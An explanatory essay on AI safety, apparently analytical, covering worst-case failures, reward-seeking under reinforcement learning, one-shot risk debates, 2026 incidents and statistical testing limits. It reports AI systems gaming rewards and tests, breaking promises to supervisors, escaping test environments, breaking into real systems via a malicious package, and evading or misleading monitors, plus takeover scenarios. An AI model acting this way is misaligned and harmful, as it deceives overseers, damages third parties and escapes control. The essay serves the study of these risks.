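|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user, over a year | 7,300 | 0.7% |
| A blind search | 1,000,000 | 63% |
| A longer blind search | 4,600,000 | 99% |
| A search of the riskiest 0.1% of situations | 4,600 | 99% |

A system has average-case safety if its failure rate, over a stated distribution of situations, is below a stated level. It has worst-case safety if it doesn't fail in any situation in a stated set. A system that fails in one situation in a million is safe on average by most standards, but not in the worst case. A safety guarantee is a proof of worst-case safety, so even someone looking for failures won't find one in the set it covers.

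Most systems face both ordinary users and people trying to make them fail. If a share s of situations comes from people who know how to cause a failure, and the rest arise at random with a failure rate of p, the overall failure rate is s + (1 − s)p. If p is one in a million and s is one in 100,000, the overall rate is 11 times as high as p.

### Failures that repeat

Searching for failures works best when the same situation causes a failure every time. The sensors on the virus laboratory's airlock misread at random, so no request makes them misread every time. An attacker can only keep trying, and the controller limits the number of tries. But if a particular request always opened both doors, anyone who found it could use it whenever they liked.

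Language models have both kinds of failure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. On average, though, they answered every question in a group correctly four times out of four for only 86% of the groups.

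If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on certain questions. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six of its recorded tries, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

Different models also tend to fail the same questions. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and that version accounted for 78 of the group's 89 wrong answers. Someone who found it by testing one model could expect most of the others to fail it too.

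The researchers had searched for failures, keeping a question only if at least one model in a panel of mostly older ones had got it wrong. So a 3% error rate on this test doesn't mean that models get 3% of all easy questions wrong. Miscounting mugs also isn't a safety failure in most settings. Individual human testers also made mistakes, getting about 91% of the original questions right. The results show that a model with a high average score can still have repeatable failures, but not how many of those failures would be dangerous.

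### Human attackers

Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he thinks people have got every large language model to do something its developers didn't intend. He also argued that "the surface you have to defend is infinite". A short proof can cover infinitely many situations, such as all the sequences of requests that someone could send to the airlock controller. The problem is that nobody has such a proof for a large language model, and many people have a reason to look for its flaws.

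Ordinary software provides the best evidence of what happens when people search for flaws. The US vulnerability database recorded 45,207 software flaws between January and 27 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). At that rate, the 2026 total would be roughly double that of 2025. But attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws found.

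AI has made flaws easier to find, but attackers are no more likely to use the flaws it finds than others. The security firm VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI and confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find software flaws with AI. Of these, 126 had become published vulnerabilities, and attackers were known to have used one.

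These figures suggest that attackers will not exploit every flaw. Some flaws are hard to exploit or offer an attacker nothing worth having, and defenders fix others in time. However, VulnCheck can count only the attacks that someone has noticed, so the true share of exploited flaws is probably higher.

A low share of exploited flaws also doesn't mean that a particular target is safe. Attackers need only one flaw to get in, so most flaws may go unused even if there are many attacks. If a company's software has 50 known flaws, and each has an independent 1.3% chance of being exploited, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is about 48%.

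The number of exploited vulnerabilities can also grow while the share stays the same. In 2025 attackers exploited 422 of more than 40,000 new vulnerabilities, or about 1%, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. If the number of new vulnerabilities doubles in 2026 and attackers exploit the same share, they will exploit about 840.

Defenders search for flaws too, and it matters who finds one first. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to its list of those known to be under attack. Attackers had exploited about 23% of them (roughly 116) on or before the day they became public, down from 29% in 2025. Defenders had no public warning in those cases, but they had at least some in the rest.

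The record of software security therefore supports part of the case for pessimism. If a widely used system has flaws and people gain by finding them, they will probably find some. But most attackers want things like money or secrets, and would have no use for a flaw that killed everyone. This evidence supports a forecast of extinction only if a catastrophic flaw exists and someone who wants a catastrophe can find and use it.

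### Searching for a high score

A search can find failures even if nobody is hostile. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for a high score on it. If a school's funding depends on exam results, for example, teachers may drill pupils on past papers, and the results then reveal less about what the pupils understand.

Suppose an AI writes n plans for running a laboratory, and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n selection. For 999 plans in 1,000, the score equals the plan's true value, and these values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. A mistake in the scoring program gives the other plan a score of 100, although its true value is −50.

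| Number of plans | Chance of choosing a bad plan | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1% | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 18.5 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 66.9 | −27.9 |

The search is very useful when there are ten plans to choose from, but when there are 1,000 it usually picks a disastrous one, even though only one plan in 1,000 is bad. Someone who watched only the score would think the results kept getting better.

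Searching harder doesn't always backfire like this. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A high-scoring plan's true value is then, on average, half as far above the mean as its score is. More searching keeps helping, though by less each time. The best-scoring of 10, 100 and 1,000 plans will have true values averaging about 1.1, 1.8 and 2.3 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean.

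The outcome is much worse if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are far more common than under a bell curve. For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than x is one in x<sup>2</sup>. Among a million plans, the largest error will typically be around 1,000, while the best true value will be only about 5 standard deviations above average. The plan with the highest score will almost always have the largest error, and on average it will be no better than a plan picked at random.

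Even then, the search is only wasted effort. It does harm if the plans with the largest scoring errors also tend to be bad ones, as in the table. For instance, the easiest way to get an enormous score might be to disable the laboratory's alarms so that they never record a problem. So Goodhart's law makes failures more likely, but how bad they are depends on what the scoring program gets wrong.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an AI trained to play a boat-racing game. OpenAI rewarded it for points, expecting it to finish the race, but it learned to drive in circles hitting the same targets.

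More recent models have learned subtler shortcuts. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which language models learned, for example, to overstate the correctness of their answers or to change a score they could access. In some cases their normal performance stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common, so developers who looked only at performance would have had no reason to worry.

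### What reinforcement learning selects for

The boat and the language models were trained with reinforcement learning. A grader, usually a program or another AI, scores a model's attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This amounts to a long search for high scores, so it can find the grader's mistakes even if the model doesn't represent the grader at all.

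A model might also learn to work out what the grader rewards and aim for that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from "reward-hacking", which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The boat hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of a reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example if it decides not to cheat on a test because it expects the grader to notice.

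Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves the same as a model that does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell the two apart by training two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones, while the other learned the reverse. If both copies write code in the style they think the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader ahead of users.

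The researchers first tried this on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for the grader and leadership models, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers suspect that its training had not worked well.

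They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. The trend was clear on some tasks but weak or mixed on others.

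Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then giving it a task it could finish only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

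The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was also more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Reinforcement learning had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward, rather than simply making it dishonest. This is worrying because a grader can be wrong or absent. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

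In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. How developers train a model may therefore make a large difference, although one small project can't show which part of the training matters.

### Why traits spread

Other researchers are trying to predict which traits training will make more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, also applies to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, it is:

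change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

Covariance measures how strongly two things vary together. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are overconfident, and that the grader accepts 60% of these but only 50% of the rest. If training makes each type of answer more common in proportion to how often the grader accepts it, the overconfident share rises to about 23% after one round, 61% after ten and 91% after twenty, even though nobody set out to reward overconfidence. When Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on language models, its estimates closely tracked the changes they measured.

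*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several types of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. If there are 100 kinds of task, a strategy that works in all of them gets practice every time, while a trick that works in only one gets practice only there. In the earlier, simpler model described in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can also come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough.

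But doing what the developers want also works in many environments. If the grader always rewarded it, reward-seeking would have no advantage. Suppose the grader is right 99% of the time, and an obedient model earns the reward in 99% of tasks while a perfect reward-seeker earns it in all of them. If training again favors strategies in proportion to their rewards, the odds in favor of reward-seeking grow 100-fold in about 460 rounds. With a grader that is right 99.99% of the time, this takes about 46,000 rounds. Better graders can therefore greatly weaken the pressure toward reward-seeking, even if they are imperfect.

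*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts an AI's motivations from how strongly training selects for them and how likely they were to begin with. So developers might also prevent reward-seeking by giving a model good habits before reinforcement learning starts.

Reinforcement learning can make good traits more common too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. The models improved on most alignment tests. This is good evidence that a search for high scores doesn't have to produce bad behavior, though a reward-seeking model might also do well on such tests.

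### When an AI would look for failures

People already attack software, so developers of any widely available AI need to consider the worst case as well as the average. But the AI itself has a reason to search for weaknesses in its safeguards only if its aims conflict with those of its overseers. A chess program examines millions of positions but never looks for a way to release a virus, because that wouldn't help it win.

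Undecidability doesn't show that there will be such a conflict, because Rice's theorem applies equally to programs that help people and programs that harm them. Evidence of a conflict has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments on trained models or the counting argument about possible goals, though the counting argument is weaker.

The o3 experiments are evidence that a conflict can arise, since the late version often broke its word when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task. But wanting a high score is very different from wanting to get rid of humanity, and a reward-seeker might be content to do good work for a well-designed grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that in the extreme case it might try to take control of the reward process, which could be catastrophic if the AI were powerful enough. Nobody knows how likely that is. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*,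 which discusses a wider group of AIs that aim for whatever training selects, says it is far from certain that such AIs will arise.

Suppose there is a chance c that a powerful AI's aims conflict with those of its overseers, and a chance f that it then finds and uses a fatal weakness. If there is no conflict, let the chance of a fatal accident be a. Then:

risk of catastrophe = cf + (1 − c)a

If c is 10%, f is 50% and a is one in 10,000, the risk is about 5%, nearly all of it from the first term. If c is 1% instead, the risk is about 0.5%. A proof that the safeguards had no fatal weakness would reduce f to zero. Without one, f could be high or low, and estimating c still requires evidence about the AI's aims. Developers can lower c with better training and f with better safeguards, and halving either one roughly halves the risk in this example.

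## Whether a serious failure can be survived and learned from

Engineers usually make a technology safer by letting it fail, finding out why and fixing the cause. Cars and aircraft became much safer this way. Trial and error doesn't work when the stakes are one-shot, meaning that nobody can undo the first serious failure or learn from it. Yampolskiy assumes that AI has such stakes when he warns that any mistake could be the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the fullest case for this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

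### Before and after

The book divides AI development into two periods. Before a certain point, an AI is too weak to kill everybody or to stop people from changing its goals. After that point, it would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Developers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it, on the first try.

The early tests are also run on a different kind of system. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make him the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good behavior there wouldn't reveal much about what he would do with an army.

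Developers could try to fool a weaker AI into thinking it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for this is less capable than the one people need to worry about, and that hearing about a weapon is different from building one. Researchers could also study an AI's internal workings to predict what it would do with a real opportunity, but they would have to rely on a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable. Nobody can test that theory on a superintelligence without risking a takeover.

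A theory can pass a huge number of tests and still fail in new conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that aliens offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery, but will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists then discover Newton's laws, which fit almost everything they can observe. A delivery planned with those laws would fail, because the laws don't hold near the speed of light. The only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit.

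Yudkowsky and Soares don't insist on a safety proof. They acknowledge that engineers sometimes get a space probe right the first time, using robust tools and theories that predict well, but argue that AI researchers have neither. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a one-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. They can set that target partly because people have built thousands of bridges and studied the ones that fell. If AI developers get only one chance, they would have to do at least as well without any such record.

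### What one-shot stakes add

Having only one chance to get AI right makes a failure worse and leaves no opportunity to learn from it, but it doesn't make the failure likely. Suppose two AIs each get one opportunity to kill everybody. One has a 0.1% chance of taking it and the other a 60% chance. Neither has a safety proof, and nobody could recover if either failed. Yet humanity would almost certainly survive the first AI and probably not the second.

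Now suppose that a failure would destroy only a laboratory, and that engineers would learn enough from it to make the next version a tenth as likely to fail. The more dangerous AI would then have only a 3.6% chance of failing twice in a row (60% × 6%). If the first failure could not be survived, the chance of catastrophe would be the full 60%. Knowing the failure rate in advance is much more important in that case, but the higher stakes are not evidence of what the rate is.

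Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need another premise to forecast that everyone will die. They argue that training gives an AI preferences that its makers can't predict and that are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They compare this to evolution, which gave humans a love of ice cream that nobody could easily have foreseen.

The AI company Mechanize disputes the comparison between training and evolution in an essay that S.K. reposted with critical notes. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what the animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every number in a neural network. Mechanize thinks training is more like raising a child in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, where the child will predictably come to condemn it too. S.K. points to a model that became obsessed with spirals, which looks like a drive that nobody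 intended. This dispute is about how often training fails, and it doesn't depend on whether people could survive the failures.

An AI that starts causing harm won't necessarily cause a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the initial failure from its spread, people's failure to stop it, and their failure to recover, and notes that evidence for one of these steps doesn't automatically support the others. A failure that stops partway can serve as a warning, because people survive it and can look for its cause. The main disagreement about whether humanity gets only one chance is over how many useful warnings there will be.

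### The case for many chances

In 2019 Rohin Shah expected that before any AI could cause extinction, people would see lesser failures with the same underlying cause, understand them and fix them. He argued that an AI working against people must at some point have learned that doing so is worthwhile, and that people could notice it learning this. Shah conceded that this argument couldn't justify more than 99% confidence.

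Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, makes a similar case in *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* (2025). He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book draws too sharp a line between current AI and superintelligence. He says AI's abilities have grown quickly but continuously, and different skills pass the human level at different times. People who use AI also become more capable, including at defending themselves and at controlling newer AI.

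Barak's version of the story about Bob has many generations of Bobs. The first ones do short coding tasks, later ones do the work of an intern and then of a manager, and eventually one may become a real mayor. For the first visible failure to be the end of the world, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly, even though they do nothing else perfectly. Barak finds this highly unlikely and expects failures that grow in size. But he doesn't conclude that AI will be safe, because he thinks humanity is "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots".

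The more opportunities hostile AIs have to give themselves away, the harder it is for them to stay hidden. If they had 10,000 opportunities, each with an independent 0.1% chance of exposing them, the chance that none would is about 0.005%. But the chances may not be independent, because copies of one model may all reason the same way and so could all stay hidden in the same circumstances. People would also have to recognize a slip as a sign of hostility instead of dismissing it as an ordinary error.

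Mechanize adds that there is a wide range between powerless and unstoppable. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. AIs with similar power could resist control in some circumstances but not others, which would give people time to observe and correct problems.

### Why warnings might not come

Smooth growth in ability can still produce a sudden change in behavior. One commenter on Barak's review imagined an AI whose chance of taking over successfully rises by one percentage point a day. If it acts only when it thinks the chance has reached 23%, it would behave perfectly for 22 days and then attack. Developers might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points. It would then attack on day 18, with an 18% chance of success, so people would have an 82% chance of surviving to study the attempt.

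Some AIs might attack earlier without being tricked. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon with one that has different goals would gain nothing by waiting, so it might try even with a 10% chance of success. The attempt would have a 90% chance of failing, which would give people a warning. But if they didn't fix the problem and ten such AIs tried in turn, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 65%.

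The danger is greater if an AI is content to let a later one take over in its place. Another commenter described a case in which every hostile AI above a certain level of ability can hide reliably, while takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the hostile AIs that hide badly, which may differ in important ways from those that hide well. Barak agrees that scheming is among the harder problems to study, but thinks researchers can still learn something useful from current models.

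Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has a different reason for thinking there may be only one chance. Companies will probably use each model to help design the next. A misaligned model could sabotage safety research and pass its own goals on to its successor, long before either could take over the world. The decisive failure might then look like an ordinary research result that happened to be wrong. Hubinger thinks current models are quite well aligned, and he considers each route to catastrophe he has described less than 50% likely.

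An optimist could answer that the same process can pass on good goals, since each aligned model can help align the next. If each generation has a 99% chance of succeeding, the chance that 20 in a row succeed is about 82%. People can improve these odds by returning to the last good model when a bad one appears, but only if they can recognize the bad one. Hubinger reported that Anthropic still relied heavily on human review to catch alignment problems.

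### Fixes that only hide a problem

Shah recognized that people might respond to a warning with a superficial fix. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 20% of test cases, and its developers train it until their monitor finds no harmful actions. The training may have removed the cause, but the test result would be the same if it had instead taught the model to evade the monitor, and the model could then still act harmfully undetected.

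One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming expects that, by default, the rate of observed misbehavior will fall to zero as models become better at recognizing tests, "and it will seem like progress". Companies also have a commercial reason to train away any misbehavior that customers notice, even if the companies don't understand it. But they might tolerate some misbehavior if the model is useful enough.

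Even a genuine fix may not work on a more capable AI. In the debate under the review, one critic of Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so new conditions don't always matter. Their defenders replied that an AI that can take over has an incentive to betray people, which a weaker AI mostly lacks. This difference is real, but it matters only if the AI's aims conflict with people's.

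### The incidents of 2026

Several lesser failures have now happened. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic described how Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations, and it encouraged other AI labs to look for similar cases.

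In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers these three incidents and a fourth. In each one, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a target computer and find a piece of secret information. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did, because someone had set up the environment wrongly. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

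The failures were harder to notice than Shah's argument might suggest. The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed it. Anthropic then searched much more widely, through about 481 million records, and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic's first explanation was also wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Researchers later reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuing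 a task.

Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems in earlier tests. For instance, one model had searched for users' login details, and another had found excuses for fixing prices in a business exercise. This supports Barak's prediction that failures will grow rather than arrive without warning. But these warnings didn't prevent the later failures, and Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't revealed how serious the problem was.

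Anthropic then tested eight models in simulated versions of such situations. The table lists them roughly from oldest to newest.

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in a capture-the-flag exercise | Runs with an attempt to escape the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
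| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models do much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. Attempts to escape have fallen over several generations, which is encouraging. In the capture-the-flag exercise, however, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully more often than Opus 4.6, so most of the apparent improvement comes from comparing them with an unusually bad model. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact ranking of the models, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior.

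When the two newest models did something severely harmful, they always stated that the situation was simulated, and they were right. The test therefore can't establish what they would do if they believed the harm was real. This is a small version of the problem with Bob, even though nobody thinks these models could take over the world.

Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause of the biased reasoning. It suspects that updated training has reduced the problem, and it found that more alignment training lowered the rate of biased reasoning on a test it hadn't trained for. An unexplained failure, like the shift in Mercury's orbit, is a reason to distrust the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory will fail badly.

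These failures were also unlike the ones that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. People may learn a lot from them about recklessness, but much less about a patient AI that conceals its aims. However, a monitor that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because mistaken reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Deliberately false reasoning could mislead such a monitor in the same way.

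### How the companies responded

Anthropic believes that disconnecting test environments from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so better isolation would have blocked those actions without changing the model's tendency to take them. Anthropic has since added tests for this behavior, strengthened its monitoring and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which will have access to confidential information.

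OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the results of internal safety tests (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

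This is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on a warning even when doing so hurts the company. It is also evidence that newer models aren't automatically safer. What OpenAI does next matters more than the cancellation. It will have learned something if it finds and removes the cause, but if it only keeps producing versions until one passes, the test gradually loses its value. For example, if each unsafe version has a 20% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five unsafe versions passes is about 67%.

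Learning also depends on employees being willing to report bad news. The Associated Press reported in October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, an accusation they dispute. Other researchers, such as Jacob Coxon at Anthropic, have resigned because they don't trust their companies to handle the danger. A disputed dismissal doesn't show that OpenAI ignores warnings, and people who resign may be unusually pessimistic. But Shah's argument depends on companies fixing the problems they find, so it is weaker if staff become afraid to report them, even if there are plenty of warnings.

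### Evidence that lessons carry over

Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change the pessimists' minds. One commenter wanted models to have almost no safety failures, such as deleting a company's whole codebase, in tasks they are capable of doing. This commenter would also accept a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a simple language model from 2019. Another objected that aiming for zero failures encourages training that hides problems. A low failure rate would therefore be more convincing on tests that the developers hadn't seen or trained for.

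Researchers could learn more by predicting results in advance. They could develop a fix on one generation of models, write down how well it should work on the next, and then apply it unchanged. If the predictions kept coming true, including after large jumps in ability, that would support Barak's view that lessons carry over. If fixes regularly failed until researchers adjusted them for the new model, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares, because with only one try there would be no time to adjust them.

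It would also help to show that researchers have found the cause of a failure and not just a way to suppress it. If they understand the cause, they should be able to bring the failure back as well as remove it. Anthropic took a step toward this with a simplified simulation of an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. None of eight Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat for reward did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that cheating in training can lead to much more serious misbehavior, so developers have good reason to remove opportunities to cheat.

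To test whether they can detect hidden hostility, investigators could try to identify models deliberately trained to scheme among increasingly capable models, using only methods developed on weaker ones. If their success rate stayed high as the models improved, there would be more reason to trust the methods on the next model. If it fell steadily, developers would have a warning before anyone was hurt. Even a perfect record would leave some doubt about an AI that could take over, because every model in the experiment would have been weak enough to test safely.

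## How small a probability tests can establish

Even a perfect test record leaves some doubt about what a system will do next. How much depends on how many tests the system passed, and a short calculation gives a limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes n independent tests, and its chance of failing each one was p. The chance of a perfect record was then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out is the solution of:

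(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If no test fails, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about three divided by the number of tests. A bound of one in a million requires three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the same bound requires about 4.7 million tests.

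| Upper bound on the failure rate | Tests needed, with no failures | Time needed at 10,000 tests a day |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours |
| One in a million | 3 million | 10 months |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 820 years |

Stuart Russell sets the limit for the risk of extinction at one in 100 million per year. Confirming by observation alone that the risk is within this limit would take 300 million years without an extinction, about a thousand times as long as our species has existed.

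### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers ran into this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If ten copies ran side by side, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average, and with 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years.

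Testing can take too long even if we fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one.

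Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But the teams may all misunderstand the same requirement. If this makes two versions fail together once in ten million hours, over 300 times as often, a century of testing would have only about an 8% chance of revealing it. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

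Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what people should expect after a perfect record if they started with no idea how reliable the system was:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

Here t<sub>0</sub> is the number of hours the system has already run without failing. After 1,000 such hours, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million.

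People who are more confident in a system before testing can also be more confident afterward, but the tests add little to their confidence. In one version of the calculation, an engineer who gives a system an even chance of lasting 999,000 hours, and then watches it run perfectly for 1,000 hours, should now give it an even chance of lasting a million.

Faster computers now let engineers simulate far more hours of use. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcome this but conclude that their basic message still holds. It remains uncertain whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can recognize a failure. If the checking program misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the probability of failure doubles. If it can't recognize a certain kind of failure at all, no number of tests can limit how probable that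 kind is. Ord and colleagues consider one in a thousand a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in a simple calculation, so a slip in the analysis could matter more than anything the tests measured.

Littlewood and Strigini don't think the same limit applies to every system. Some nuclear protection systems could in principle consist of a few lines of code, and engineers may have good reason to believe that such a program contains no faults. If they are 99% sure of this, the chance that a fault makes it fail is at most 1%, however long it runs. This kind of evidence makes billions of tests unnecessary, but it is hardest to get for large, complex systems, including the most capable AI models.

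### What 271 million driverless miles show

Driverless taxis are a good test of how far experience can replace proof. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but an independent study of about 50 million miles also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

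Injury crashes are common enough to compare this way. If a kind of event has never happened in 271 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Road deaths in the United States occur at roughly that rate, so even 271 million miles without a death would barely show that the cars were no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo acknowledges that it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes.

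The evidence for individual cities is more limited. In three of them, the cars had no crash that caused a serious injury or death. The rates in the table are per million miles.

| City | Miles driven | Upper bound on Waymo's rate of serious crashes | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

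Waymo's records in Los Angeles and Atlanta are equally clean. In Los Angeles, the cars almost certainly have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But in Atlanta, cars that drove only as well as a typical human would have about a 15% chance of a record that clean, so the city's data alone can't show that Waymo is safer there.

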